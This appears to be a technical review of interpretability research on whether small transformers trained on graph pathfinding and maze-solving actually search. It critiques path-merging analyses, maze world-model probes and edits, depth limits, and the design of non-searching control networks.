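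Saparov and colleagues introduced the second change in step 2, raising a weight, because at some layers a position attends strongly to every token except one, and the low weight on that token transmits the information. If step 2 marks nothing, they use the entries that lower the logit most.

On the nine-node chain, step 4 would identify the layer 3 merge between node 1's position, which holds {1, 2, 3}, and node 3's position, which holds {3, 4, 5}. The entry depends on node 3, the only node in both sets, because renaming it on either side breaks the match and renaming node 5 has no effect. Saparov and colleagues also accept merges based on position, in which a head matches a node one step beyond the current set. Such a merge covers one more edge, because {1, 2} can join directly with {3, 4}.

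The thresholds in steps 3 and 4 depend on $d$, but the paper doesn't make its value clear. It gives a hidden size of 16, which would make the thresholds 0.2 and 0.4. But the networks represent each token and each position as a one-hot vector (a single 1 and the rest 0s) and join the two end to end. With 128 positions, 41 node names and three markers, $d$ would be at least 172 and the thresholds about 0.66 and 1.31. Anyone who reuses the method should take $d$ from the released code.

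The code is also a better guide than the printed pseudocode for step 5. In the pseudocode, a receiving position gains only the features that determined the attention, not everything the sending position contains. For example, in the edge 1→2, the token for 2 may attend to the token for 1 only because the two are adjacent. The bookkeeping would then record two locations for the token for 2 but not node 1, which would leave later merges that depend on node 1 unexplained. A working version presumably passes on all the contents. If so, the procedure infers most members of each set from the bookkeeping and tests only those that some later entry uses.

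Saparov and colleagues give the cost in forward passes as

$$L \cdot n^2 \cdot m \cdot F$$

where $L$ is the number of layers, $n$ the length of the input, $m$ the number of inputs and $F$ the number of features to perturb. Six layers and 128 tokens make 98,304 attention entries. With up to 41 node names and 128 positions to perturb, the formula gives as many as 16.6 million passes for one input and 33 billion for 2,000 inputs. This is best read as an upper limit, since step 4 applies only to marked entries. Doubling the length of the prompt would multiply the cost by about eight, because $F$ grows along with $n$.

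### What the procedure found

The 2,000 inputs consisted of 100 naive graphs and 1,900 balanced graphs, with 100 balanced graphs for each lookahead from 1 to 19. In the network trained on the full balanced distribution, path merging explained 97% of the naive graphs and between 92% and 99% of the balanced graphs at every lookahead.

Saparov and colleagues also counted how many merges were "maximal", meaning they joined the largest sets available at that layer. The next table shows these results alongside the accuracy of the same networks, which they measured on separate samples. All values are percentages.

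| Trained on | Lookahead | Correct answers | Inputs explained | Maximal merges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 4 | 100 | 99 | 69 |
| Balanced | 12 | 99 | 97 | 81 |
| Balanced | 19 | 98 | 92 | 86 |
| Balanced, up to 12 | 1 | 100 | 76 | 69 |
| Balanced, up to 12 | 12 | 100 | 99 | 74 |
| Balanced, up to 12 | 19 | 50 | 84 | 78 |
| Naive | 4 | 93 | 97 | 47 |
| Naive | 5 | 26 | 88 | 23 |
| Naive | 9 | 36 | 59 | 15 |
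| Naive | 19 | 52 | 67 | 32 |

With only 100 inputs for each lookahead, differences of a few points mean little.

Even the network trained on all lookaheads makes many merges that aren't maximal. Saparov and colleagues say this is because the network has more layers than it needs and the training lookaheads don't line up with powers of two. This is plausible for the network trained on lookaheads up to 12, because the correct first step is at most 11 edges from the goal and five layers of maximal merging already reach 16. Merges just large enough for lookahead 12 could also fall short on harder graphs, which is how Saparov and colleagues explain that network's failure to generalise fully.

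At lookahead 20, however, the first step is 19 edges from the goal. Five layers are enough only if the network relies on position-based merges, which could reach 31 edges. If it merges overlapping sets instead, it needs all six layers, and only some of the merges can be smaller than the maximum. The share of merges that are maximal rises from 69% to 86% as the lookahead grows, which fits this explanation.

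Saparov and colleagues found the clearest sign of doubling when they looked at which nodes copy from which. They counted merges between nodes on the correct path in 100 graphs with lookahead 9. In the network trained on all lookaheads, a node mostly copies from the node one step before it in layers 1 and 2, two steps before it in layer 3, and four steps before it in layer 4. These distances add up to a reach of eight edges, which is the distance between the first step and the goal. The copying runs from earlier nodes to later ones, so each position collects the nodes that lead to it, and the network appears to search backwards from the goal.

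The network trained on lookaheads up to 12 is less consistent across layers. Layers 1 and 4 mostly collect earlier nodes, while layers 2 and 3 mostly collect later ones. Saparov and colleagues suggest that the direction depends on the random starting weights. But the two networks also had different training data, so comparing them can't show whether the weights or the data caused the difference. Training several networks on the same data from different starting weights would be a better test.

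### Does an explained input mean that the network searched?

For the network trained on all lookaheads, the high share of explained inputs is consistent with its accuracy. The other two networks show that the criterion is too lenient. At lookahead 5, the network trained on naive graphs gets only 26% of its answers right, yet 88% of the inputs count as explained by merging. At lookahead 19, the network trained on lookaheads up to 12 does no better than guessing between two arms, yet 84% of the inputs still count as explained.

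Saparov and colleagues don't say whether they excluded inputs that the network got wrong. If they included those inputs, and the accuracy sample is representative, at least 62 of the 100 inputs in the first case counted as explained although the network's answer was wrong. If they excluded them, the second case is just as problematic, because a network at chance gives correct answers only by luck, and most of those answers counted as explained.

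The criterion requires that information about every node on the correct path reach the last position, but it doesn't seem to require the network to determine that the pieces connect. On the nine-node chain, the last position could receive {1, 2, 3, 4, 5} from the start's side and {6, 7, 8, 9} from the goal's side, with nothing linking the two sets. If a rival arm delivered its nodes in the same way, the network could choose the right arm only by chance. Alternatively, the network might join the sets and fail only when it chooses the answer. The procedure can't distinguish these cases because it follows attention, not how the last position turns its contents into a node name.

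The share of maximal merges tracks accuracy in one network but not in another. In the network trained on naive graphs, it drops from 47% to 23% between lookaheads 4 and 5, where accuracy also collapses. But in the network trained on lookaheads up to 12, it is 74% at lookahead 12, where the network is always right, and 78% at lookahead 19, where its answers are no better than guesses.

### Other mechanisms

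Saparov and colleagues say their method doesn't require knowing the algorithm in advance. This is true of the first five steps, which would produce a computation graph for any algorithm that works through attention. But the sixth step keeps only entries that fit one expected pattern. The percentages therefore measure how often a complete set of merges is present, but not how much of the network's computation the merges make up.

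The network trained on lookaheads up to 12 probably also uses a shortcut. At lookahead 1 it answers every question correctly, but merging explains only 76% of the inputs. In a balanced graph with lookahead 1, the goal is a neighbour of the start, so the right answer is the goal. A network could check for that one edge, or copy the goal, without merging anything.

Other studies have found transformers that follow paths one step at a time. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) reports interventions on networks answering questions that link several relations, such as "the $r_2$ of the $r_1$ of $e$". Changing the entity reached after one step has the most effect in the first layer, changing the entity reached after two steps has the most effect in the second and third layers, and so on. A network that worked this way would need about eight layers for the nine-node chain.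 It might still pass step 6, because each lookup adds a node to what a position already holds, so the explained share alone is not enough to infer doubling.

*Spectral Journey* (2025) describes an algorithm that uses distances between the vectors representing edges. It also cites work by Khona and colleagues, whose networks find paths in directed graphs without cycles using distances between the vectors representing nodes. Such a network could choose the neighbour whose vector is closest to the goal's without storing a list of reachable nodes. A procedure that looked only for merges could easily miss this method, or mistake some of the network's attention for merging.

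Two design choices also make Saparov's networks unusually easy to interpret. One-hot embeddings keep names and positions in separate coordinates at the input, so a researcher can change either without changing the other. Using one attention head per layer reduces redundancy, which matters because steps 2 and 3 may miss an entry if another entry delivers the same information. This can still happen with one head, because the same node appears at several positions, but it would be more common with several heads.

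Each position can attend to later positions as well as earlier ones, so it can collect nodes from anywhere in the edge list. In a network that reads from left to right, the order of the edges would determine which sets can merge at which positions, as it does in the tree network. Saparov and colleagues trained left-to-right networks with learned token embeddings only to test how well they learned larger graphs, and don't report extracting algorithms from them. It is therefore unknown how well the method would work on an ordinary language model, even with enough compute.

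### Using the result as a label

The network trained on the full balanced distribution is a good candidate for the label "bounded reachability". It solves graphs that defeat the obvious shortcuts, the expected merges appear on almost all inputs, and the distances over which it copies match the theory. No experiment yet shows that the merges produce the answer, but causal scrubbing could test this. If a position holds only a reachable set, its activation should be interchangeable with one from another graph where the node, its reachable set, and the token's location are the same.

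A test that takes less compute, and is suitable for labelling individual inputs, is to block a merge on the correct arm and see whether the network switches to a rival arm. Blocking a merge further along the rival arm should leave the answer unchanged, although in a graph with only two arms the network might be choosing by elimination. This test makes sense only at lookaheads where the network's accuracy is well above chance, and only on inputs that it answers correctly. In the network trained on naive graphs, these conditions would exclude all inputs with a lookahead of 5 or more, including hundreds that the published criterion counts as explained.

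## Recover the algorithm in mazes: a map without a proven search

Researchers have found where maze-solving transformers store the layout of the maze, and have changed the networks' routes by editing that stored layout. They have not traced how the networks choose a route. The accounts of the tree and directed-graph networks cover the process from the list of edges to the first step, while the two maze studies, both co-authored by Ivanitskiy, cover only the early part.

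The networks process tokens from left to right, and their prompts resemble the edge lists used for trees. Each grid cell has its own token, and each connection takes four tokens: a cell, a connector, the neighbouring cell and a semicolon. The prompt then gives the start, the target and a marker that opens the path. After that, the network outputs the shortest route one cell at a time.

### The whole layout in one vector

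*Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers* (Ivanitskiy et al.) analyses two networks. The larger, nicknamed "jirpy", has 12 layers and about 9.6 million parameters and was trained on mazes with many forks. The smaller, "hallway", has six layers and 1.2 million parameters and was trained only on mazes without forks.

The team looked for the maze in jirpy's activations at the marker that opens the path, where the model can attend to the whole prompt. For each of the four sides of every cell, they trained a linear probe to predict whether there is a wall. A 6×6 maze requires 144 probes, all applied to the same activation vector. The probes were most accurate at layer 2, and their combined predictions reproduced whole mazes with few mistakes.

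Probes can get many of these walls right without any information from the network. The outer walls are always there, and in a loop-free maze that fills a 6×6 grid, more than half of the inner sides are open. Answering "wall" for every outer side and "open" for every inner side would be right for 65% of the sides. The best networks in the team's wider comparison had probe accuracies above 90%, so they seem to contain the layout.

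During jirpy's training, the map became more accurate as the network got better at solving mazes. This suggests that the two are connected, but the team also found networks that solved mazes well without a map that linear probes could read.

The other main finding is **adjacency heads**, which are attention heads that attend to the cells one step away through an opening. To find them, the team measured how far each head's output pointed towards the correct next token and away from the average of the others. This measure is correlational, and *Linearly Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers* (2024), a workshop paper by the same team, calls the evidence for these heads preliminary. Even if the heads work as described, they only pick out the legal moves, so in the two-arm graph such a head would attend to A and D alike.

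The adjacency head was in the hallway model, which has no clear linear map, and the map was in the jirpy model. The two findings therefore don't show a single mechanism in which adjacency heads use the map to find a path to the target.

The first step was the hardest for both networks. On 6×6 loop-free mazes, jirpy got the first step right 87% of the time and a randomly chosen later cell in the path (excluding the target) right 99% of the time. Cells in such a maze have just under two openings on average, so a guess at the first step would be right somewhat more than half the time. Jirpy therefore does better than guessing, but it could still be using a heuristic.

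### Where the network stores each connection

Spies and colleagues report that earlier attempts to change a network's behaviour through the probe directions failed. They trained new networks and looked for the map in a different way. Their two best networks, "Stan" and "Terry", each have six layers and about 19 million parameters. Stan learns a separate vector for each position in the prompt. Terry uses rotary encoding, which builds the distance between tokens into the attention calculation.

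In both networks, heads in the first layer gather each connection's two cells at the semicolon that follows them, by attending one and three tokens back. In Stan, the heads divide the cells by location. If the grid were coloured like a chessboard, one head would mostly copy cells of one colour and the other two would mostly copy cells of the other. Neighbouring cells always have different colours, so together the heads can collect both ends of a connection.

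Stan's pattern changes at about position 100, after which the heads attend five and seven tokens back, to the previous connection. A 5×5 maze without loops has 24 connections, or 96 tokens, so the list ends near this position in many of the training mazes. The shift may only reflect less training on later positions. A researcher who looked for a late connection only at its own semicolon could miss it.

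To find the individual connections in the activations, Spies and colleagues used a **sparse autoencoder**, a second network that learns to rewrite an activation vector as a sum of a few features from a large set. In its standard form, it computes

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e x + b_e), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d f + b_d$$

where $x$ is the activation vector, $f$ lists how strongly each feature is active, and $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction. Training minimises

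$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |f_i|$$

so the autoencoder has to reconstruct the vector accurately while keeping most features at zero. Unlike a probe, it isn't told what to look for. Here it turned vectors of 512 numbers into 2,048 features, of which about 21 were active at a time in Terry and 28 in Stan. Replacing the activations after the first layer with their reconstructions left the networks' behaviour unchanged.

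The autoencoder's features don't come with labels. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) point out in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* that it's hard to judge an autoencoder when nobody knows which features it should find. Mazes make this easier because their connections are known. For each connection, Spies and colleagues trained a decision tree on 10,000 examples to predict from the features whether the connection was present, then checked which features the tree used.

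In Terry, a single feature represented each connection almost perfectly. In Stan, two features together represented each connection, one specific to it and one shared by all connections. Spies and colleagues suspect that this explains the earlier failures, because moving the activations along a single probe direction would also have disturbed the shared feature.

They also checked whether the features matched the heads they had found. When they replaced a head's output at a semicolon with its average over mazes without that connection, the corresponding features changed. In Stan, each head affected features in the part of the grid it copied from. The pattern in Terry was harder to interpret.

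### Editing the map changes the route

None of this shows that the networks use the map, so Spies and colleagues edited it. They added a connection by switching its feature on at every semicolon and removed one by setting its feature to zero. They tested these edits on 200 examples per connection and counted an edit as successful if the network's route fitted the altered maze. In one example, the prompt's maze had a wall between cells (1,2) and (1,3), and switching on Terry's feature for that connection changed the route as if the wall were gone.

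| | Stan | Terry |
|---|---|---|
| Mazes solved | 96.6% | 94.3% |
| First-layer heads that gather connections | 3 of 8 | 4 of 4 |
| Features for each connection | One specific, one shared | One |
| Adding a connection | Worked in 35% of cases | Worked better than removing one |
| Removing a connection | Never worked | Worked less well than adding one |

Stan's failures with removals don't show that it doesn't use the features. In a loop-free maze, removing a connection on the route leaves no way to reach the target, so a removal test needs a maze with an extra connection. The extra connection made the prompt longer than any in Stan's training, and Stan already failed on these mazes before the edit.

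Stan couldn't solve a maze with an extra connection written out as tokens, but it could sometimes use one that Spies and colleagues added as a feature. Its later layers can therefore handle more connections than the training mazes contained, as long as the extra ones don't introduce unfamiliar token positions.

Spies and colleagues present the difference between additions and removals as a general asymmetry and suggest that the networks rely more on signs that a connection is present than on signs that it is absent. Without Stan's removals, the evidence for this comes only from Terry. A simpler possible explanation is that an addition puts the feature at every semicolon, while a removal in effect deletes it from only one, and later layers could still find the connection in the original cell tokens. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) similarly argues that transformers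 in general may read and write their maps at several layers, so an effective edit may have to change more than one.

A more recent experiment supports the suspicion about probe directions. *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) studies a model that predicts a taxi's moves through a street network. Editing the taxi's position with directions computed from average activations redirected its next move in 93% of 200 scenes, compared with at most 59% for probe directions and 8% for random features. The 93% may be slightly optimistic because the researchers used the same scenes to choose the edit's strength. The maze experiments would benefit from a similar random-feature control.

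In every taxi scene, the goal was one move away, so the model had to combine its position with the map but didn't have to plan.

### Three ways to use a map

The maze edits also don't prove that the network searches. A network that searches would use the connections to compute which cells lead to the target, and it would take a shorter route if a new connection created one. But networks that don't search can also respond to this edit.

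**A wall-following rule** also needs the map. To keep to the right-hand wall, a network has to read which sides of the current cell are open, so a false opening would change its route. The plain rule can't explain Stan's and Terry's scores, because a network using it would write every wrong turn into its answer. A network that followed the wall internally and wrote only the route without its dead ends would be doing a depth-first search.

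A more plausible rule for these networks is a shortcut, moving to whichever open neighbour is closest to the target. A similar rule may explain how jirpy behaves on 7×7 mazes, which are larger than those it trained on. Its paths ended at the target 98% of the time, but only 30% of them avoided going through walls.

**A table of routes** would be incomplete, as with the trees, because covering even the loop-free mazes that fill a 5×5 grid would take more than 300 billion entries. A network could instead store common stretches of corridor and join them. It would still have to use the maze's connections to choose which stretches to retrieve, and a false connection could make it retrieve the wrong one.

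The successful additions are some evidence against stored routes. An extra connection can shorten the route only by creating a loop, and the training mazes had no loops, so the network could not have learned a complete route for the altered maze in training. But a network that heads towards the target might also pass this test, since a shortcut often leads more directly there. Such a network might also do worse on removals, where the correct route becomes a detour.

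*Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* gives a clear example of a detailed map combined with a local rule, in a transformer trained on Sudoku solutions. The network represents the state of the puzzle by rows, columns and boxes. But the circuit the researchers found in its last layer applies a beginner's rule, which is to fill in a cell when only one digit can go there. Knowing how the network stores the puzzle wouldn't have been enough to predict this rule.

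### Later work on choosing the path

No published follow-up seems to have worked out how Stan, Terry or jirpy chooses its route. *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?* (2026) discusses both maze studies in its review of earlier work but mentions no findings on this step. Some studies of other networks come closer to explaining how a model chooses a route.

*From Memories to Maps* (2025) examines a transformer that uses stored experience to find a reward in tree-shaped mazes. The network appears to mark the memories that lie on the route between the root and the reward, starting at the reward and spreading outwards. To choose a move, it checks whether its current location is on the marked route, and the researchers found no sign that it plans forward from there. Marking the route counts as search in the broad sense, but it happens at the memory tokens, so a detector that examined only the token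 where the network chooses its move would find a lookup.

Another approach is to limit how far a network can attend across the maze. *One Model, Two Roles* (2026) does this with a recurrent transformer, which uses the same layers repeatedly and in two roles, one attending mostly to nearby cells and the other more widely. When the researchers confined the more local role to a 5×5 window around each cell, the network solved only 1.6% of the test mazes. The network therefore depends on more than nearby cells, although part of the drop in accuracy may have occurred because it wasn't trained with this restriction.

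Watching a model draw its answer is less informative. *TACIT* (2026) describes an image-based transformer that draws the solution over a series of steps. In all 20 mazes tested, the beginning, middle and end of the route appeared at the same step, which the paper takes as evidence against a sequential search. But the network could have worked out the route sequentially across its layers before drawing any of it.

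### Experiments that could settle the question

Without evidence about this step, Stan and Terry shouldn't receive a ground-truth label, either as networks that search or as negative controls. The tools that Spies and colleagues developed could provide much of that evidence.

| Experiment | If the network searches | If it uses a local rule | If it pieces together stored routes |
|---|---|---|---|
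| Edit a distant connection so that the correct first step changes | The first step changes | The first step stays the same | The first step changes only if a stored stretch covers the edit |
| Test on corridor shapes left out of training | Accuracy holds | Accuracy depends on how well the rule suits the shape | Accuracy drops |
| Replace the stored later part of the route with that of another maze | The first step follows the replacement | There is nothing to replace | The first step may follow, if the network retrieved the route as a whole |

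The first experiment needs no new training. Researchers could take mazes with a fork at the start, edit a connection several cells beyond it, and record only the network's first step. Sorting the results by the edit's distance from the fork would show how far ahead the map affects the network's choice. In some of the mazes, the correct first step should lead away from the target.

The second requires a new network, because the researcher has to remove every maze with, say, a particular S-shaped bend before training. If the network then solves mazes with that bend as reliably as it solves others of similar length, it can't be relying on a stored route through the bend.

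The third test is the most direct but also the hardest, because it requires first finding where the network stores the later part of the route. Terry's first layer stores single connections at the semicolons. Autoencoders trained on later layers could show whether those positions come to represent longer stretches of corridor, as they would if the model merges paths.

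## Find the depth and graph size at which the search breaks down

A network that searches does so only on a certain range of graphs, so the label "search" applies only there. For the tree network, that range is goals up to five edges away. The directed-graph network trained on lookaheads up to 12 also handles 13 and 14, but by 17 its answers are no better than guesses. The number of layers sets one limit on the range, and trained networks often fall well short of it.

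### Larger graphs make training less reliable

In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov and colleagues measured how often training succeeds as graphs grow. They kept the network at eight layers and a hidden size of 16. For each maximum graph size, they trained 14 networks from different random starting weights, each on 236 million balanced graphs. They counted a network as converged if its training accuracy reached 99.5%. The share that converged fell towards zero as the graphs grew. Even the best converged networks had a higher loss on naive graphs when they were trained on larger graphs.

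Limited reach is unlikely to be why training was harder on larger graphs. If every merge is as large as possible, eight layers cover $2^7 = 128$ edges, enough for any path in a graph of up to 129 nodes. Larger graphs also require deeper searches, because the balanced distribution includes every lookahead that fits, up to 15 with 31 nodes and up to 20 with 41. Their prompts are longer too. The experiment can't show which of these changes made training harder.

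Some of the failed runs might have succeeded with more training. The six-layer network that solved graphs of up to 41 nodes had trained on 883 million examples, almost four times the cut-off for these runs.

Saparov and colleagues then fixed the maximum graph size at 31 nodes and varied the width of the network, with four runs for each width. Wider networks reached a plateau at a loss of around 1 sooner than narrow ones, but the further training a network needed to solve the task was not clearly related to its width. Left-to-right networks with rotary position encoding had the same difficulties.

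### Writing the steps out

A network that outputs its steps needs fewer layers, because each forward pass only has to produce the next step. Saparov and colleagues tried two versions of this approach.

In the depth-first version, the prompt contains the graph and the nodes visited so far, and the network predicts the next node. The traces leave out backtracking steps. In the two-arm graph with goal C, the trace S, D, E, F continues directly with A, so the network has to backtrack past three nodes in one prediction. Three-layer networks learned the task at every graph size tested, but had more difficulty with larger graphs. On graphs of up to 35 nodes, larger networks needed fewer examples, but the extra computation per example cancelled out that advantage.

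Long jumps back, like large lookaheads, are rare in random graphs. A seven-layer network learned to make these jumps more reliably when the researchers inserted random padding between the visited nodes in its training examples. Adding padding is much simpler than designing a balanced distribution, but it didn't help with larger graphs.

The other version, selection-inference, splits each step in two. The network first outputs a visited node that still has an unvisited child, and then, given that node, outputs the child. After following S→D and D→E in the two-arm graph, it could select S and infer A, or select E and infer F. Four-layer networks again did worse as the graphs grew, and making the networks larger didn't help on graphs of up to 45 nodes.

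The networks did well at selection but poorly at inference on large graphs. This is surprising, since inference only requires looking up one edge and checking that the child is new. The small network that Xu and colleagues trained on ten-arm stars similarly never learned to name a neighbour of the start. A network can therefore fail on a large graph at a step that requires no planning.

Written steps help much more when they run backwards from the goal of a star graph, a direction in which no step involves a choice. Models that Xu and colleagues trained to write that path solved graphs with a lookahead of 20 after only 20 training updates.

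### Larger models since 2024

In December 2024, Saparov and colleagues concluded that making models larger would not lead to robust search. They allowed that *much* larger models might learn it, and that gradually harder training or architectures that reuse their layers might help. Their evidence on model size came from small networks and a few graph sizes.

Xu and colleagues tested much larger models on star graphs in April 2026. Their small network, trained from scratch, handled arms of at most three edges. GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B reached five edges after fine-tuning. GPT-5.4 reached seven with its hidden reasoning switched off and only a few examples in the prompt. Fine-tuned models also handled ten arms easily, so scale improved breadth more than depth.

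Models trained directly on graphs with arms of six, seven or eight edges never did better than guessing, but models trained on five-edge arms could solve some graphs with arms of up to eight edges.

Scale therefore extends the range, but slowly. Xu and colleagues also use a lenient standard, counting a depth as reached if accuracy is detectably above chance for at least one number of arms. Reaching seven edges by that standard is not robust search, so the 2024 conclusion has held up so far. But nobody in these experiments trained a large model on a mixture of lookaheads, which is how the small networks reached 20. Training a large model that way would be a fairer test of whether scale helps.

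### How far six layers can reach

Each algorithm makes different use of extra layers. In the table, $n$ is the number of layers.

| Method | Reach | With six layers | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stepping back from the goal | $n-1$ | 5 edges | The first layer copies the edges and the goal, and each later layer follows one edge. No other position supplies part of the path. |
| Merging reachable sets | $2^{n-1}$ | 32 edges | Every layer merges the largest sets available, and the sets share a node. Positions can attend in both directions. |
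| Ma and Sojoudi's lookahead test | $1+2^{n-3}$ | 9 edges | Hand-set weights, attention in both directions, and a width that grows with the number of nodes. |
| Undirected connectivity | $3^n$ | 729 edges | A simplified transformer receives a table of neighbours. The proof that it can reach no further also requires non-negative weights. |

Only the figure for stepping back comes from a trained six-layer network. The 32 edges for merging are a theoretical maximum, which falls to 16 if the last layer only picks the answer and could rise to 63 if merges are based on position.

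Ma and Sojoudi's construction, from a paper dated November 2026, has a shorter reach than ideal merging because only three of its six layers double the reach.

Reach can triple with each layer in the undirected task because connections run both ways. Suppose the network has stored, for each node, the set of all nodes within $r$ edges. The sets of two nodes up to $2r$ edges apart then overlap, and the network can add each set to the other. Each set extends $r$ edges from its own node, so the reach grows to $3r$. In a directed graph, merging overlapping sets would give wrong answers. With the extra edge X→B, both A and X can reach B, but neither can reach the other. Ye and colleagues found that trained two-layer networks were reliable up to 9 edges and three-layer networks up to 27, as the formula predicts.

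Parallel search can also grow much more slowly. In *Off-Distribution Generalization of Transformers for Shortest Paths*, Wang, Westover and Zhao set a transformer's weights by hand so that every node's reachable set grows by only one edge per layer. So a researcher can't predict where a network will fail just from knowing that it computes reachable sets and how many layers it has.

### What a network can express and what training finds

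These limits describe what a transformer could do with suitable weights. Ma and Sojoudi show how much the number of layers matters even for one step of depth-first search. In their prompts, the source and target of an edge are separate tokens. To find a child of the current node, a one-layer network needs the target that follows that node in the edge list, but no position yet holds both ends of an edge.

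They measure the size of a layer as

$$\text{heads} \times \text{width} \times \text{bits of precision}$$

which is roughly the number of bits that attention can bring to one position. With $N$ nodes and a dense graph, one layer needs a size that grows at least as fast as $N^2$. Two layers need only about $N \log N$, because the first can join the two ends of each edge. The difference is in the width required, not in the number of parameters or the running time.

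Yang and colleagues manage with one layer because they give the network each edge as a single vector that already contains both ends. Their network writes the path from the goal to the root, and each step computes

$$\hat{o} = \begin{pmatrix} X \\ Y \end{pmatrix} \mathrm{softmax}\left(Y^{\top} B\, x\right)$$

where $X$ holds the sources of the edges, $Y$ their targets, and $x$ the node reached so far. The only trainable part is the matrix $B$. In the ideal solution, $B$ gives a target the score $\alpha$ if it matches $x$ and 0 otherwise. In the two-arm graph with goal C, the network therefore selects B→C, then A→B, then S→A. Yang and colleagues prove that gradient descent finds this solution and that it works on unseen trees.

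The solution is exact only as $\alpha$ becomes very large. For a tree with $m$ edges, the attention on the right edge at the first step is

$$\frac{e^{\alpha}}{e^{\alpha} + m + 1}$$

With $\alpha = 5$, this is about 95% for the six edges of the two-arm graph but only 78% for a tree with 40 edges. The same weights give a less precise lookup on a larger graph, so a network could fail there even though its algorithm works for graphs of any size.

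For directed graphs, Ma and Sojoudi prove a learning result only for the two-layer network that does depth-first search, not for the deeper networks that look ahead. They keep the first layer fixed and train the second layer's attention on traces from one small graph with its node names shuffled. The resulting network makes correct moves on any directed graph with the same number of nodes. In their experiment with 16 nodes, the hardest moves to learn were those from a node with an edge back to the node the search had come from, which took about 500 times as long as the others.

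When Wang and colleagues disturbed the weights of their hand-built network, further training brought its loss back down. This suggests that the solution is stable, but it may still be hard to find from random weights. Their trained network had 11 layers and learned in sudden jumps, recognising distances of one edge after about 50 passes through the data and distances of two and three after about 80.

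Training on easier problems first can help a model learn to solve deeper ones. *Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning* proves that training on trees of depth 1 can bring the success rate on those trees arbitrarily close to 100%, while success on deeper trees still falls exponentially with depth. Further training on trees of depth 2 teaches the rest of the depth-first search, which then works on deeper trees too. Ye and colleagues also found that adding layers alone didn't produce the right algorithm, but training on graphs within the network's capacity did.

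### Grids and disconnected chains

The shape of a graph can matter as much as its size. Roy and Saparov (2025), in *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others*, trained four-layer transformers to say whether one node can reach another. Most networks discussed so far were given a graph in the prompt, but each of these had to learn a single fixed graph from pairs of nodes labelled "yes" or "no", with some pairs held back for testing.

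Accuracy on the held-back pairs was nearly perfect on a two-dimensional grid with 100 nodes, but stayed around 80% on 100 nodes split into ten separate chains. Wider networks generalised better on the grid but had higher test loss on the chains. Still with ten chains, accuracy rose from about 60% for 50 nodes to close to 100% for 200 or more.

Roy and Saparov attribute the difference to how easily a network can assign coordinates to the nodes. Every edge in their grid increases one coordinate by one, so a path exists exactly when no coordinate has to decrease. A network that has learned the coordinates can answer by comparing two pairs of numbers. Roy and Saparov argue that separate chains have no such simple arrangement, and their example is the same as the two-arm graph without S.

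One coordinate is indeed not enough for that graph, but two are:

| A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 4) | (2, 5) | (3, 6) | (4, 1) | (5, 2) | (6, 3) |

Both numbers increase along each arm, while any move between the arms decreases one of them. The same scheme works for any number of chains, so the number of coordinates can't explain why chains are harder than a two-dimensional grid.

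The amount of useful training data may explain more. The 100-node grid has 2,925 ordered pairs connected by a path, but ten chains of ten nodes have only 450. With 50 nodes, the chains have only 100 such pairs, and the test set takes at least 20 of them. Roy and Saparov suggest that the short chains provide too few examples. Comparing grids and chains with equal numbers of connected pairs would separate the effect of shape from the effect of data.

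A network that compares coordinates can be right about every pair without following any edges, so its accuracy on large grids doesn't measure how far it can search.

### Mapping the range of a network

The following procedure finds the range of one trained network, assuming that it outputs only the first step.

1. **Choose the lookaheads, sizes and shapes.** Lookahead should run from 1 to beyond both the largest value in training and the reach that theory predicts. The shapes should include equal arms, nodes with several predecessors, and a chain leading into the start. Keep the node names and the prompt length within what the network met in training, since it may fail on unfamiliar tokens or positions for reasons that have nothing to do with search.
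2. **Vary one property at a time.** Two arms with a lookahead of 5 need 11 nodes. To test the effect of size, add nodes until the graph has 21, 31 and 41, without changing the number of arms or the lookahead.
3. **Test at least 1,000 graphs in each cell**, meaning each combination of lookahead, size and shape. Use the same number of arms throughout a cell so that the chance level is known. Record whether the answer is correct, whether it is a neighbour of the start, and whether it lies on the correct arm.
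4. **Compare accuracy with chance.** Xu and colleagues use a strict significance level of $10^{-5}$. With two arms and 1,000 graphs, this requires an accuracy of about 57%. With only 100 graphs it would require more than 70%, and a network that searched on a third of them could easily pass for one that guesses.
5. **Intervene where accuracy is high.** On a sample of correctly answered graphs, block a step that the search needs, as suggested for the tree and directed-graph networks. Otherwise a shortcut that suits the shape could pass for search.

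| Result in the cell | Mark |
|---|---|
| Accuracy is close to 100%, and blocking a necessary step usually changes the answer | Searching |
| Accuracy is no better than chance, and wrong answers aren't concentrated on the correct arm | Guessing |
| Anything else | Mixed |

The position of wrong answers matters because a search can stop short. When Xu and colleagues tested fine-tuned models beyond their range, most errors were nodes further along the correct arm. In the two-arm graph with goal C, a model making this error would answer B instead of A. Its first-step accuracy would then be close to zero, although it had found the right arm.

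Inputs in a mixed cell need separate labels. As a rough guide, suppose that the network searches successfully on a share $s$ of the graphs and guesses among $k$ arms on the rest. Its accuracy is then

$$s + \frac{1-s}{k}$$

and $s$ equals the skill score introduced for star graphs. For the directed-graph network trained on lookaheads up to 12, with two arms, the share searched would be 92% at lookahead 14, 68% at 15 and 34% at 16. A heuristic could produce the same accuracies, so these numbers can't replace the test in step 5.

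Each trained network needs its own map, and comparing that map with the table of reach can suggest why the network fails. A six-layer network that steps back one edge per layer and fails just beyond five edges probably has too few layers to search further. The directed-graph network begins to fail at lookahead 15, although six layers of ideal merging would reach much further, so its training is the more likely cause.

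## Build control networks that do not search

Suppose a detector returns "search" for the tree network, the directed-graph network and every other searching network in a collection. It may be responding to the search or to other features these networks share: correct answers, answers that change with the goal, and activations that contain the graph. To find out which, a researcher needs networks that have those other features but don't search.

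| Negative control | False alarm it exposes | How to confirm that it doesn't search |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | The detector responds to the architecture or to information already in the prompt | Its answers are no better than random node names |
| Network that memorised a set of graphs | The detector takes correct answers on familiar graphs for search | Accuracy falls to chance on fresh graphs and on the old graphs with new node names |
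| Network trained on one fixed graph | The detector takes stored routes or distances for computed ones | It fails on routes that need joined pieces, or its embeddings explain its success |
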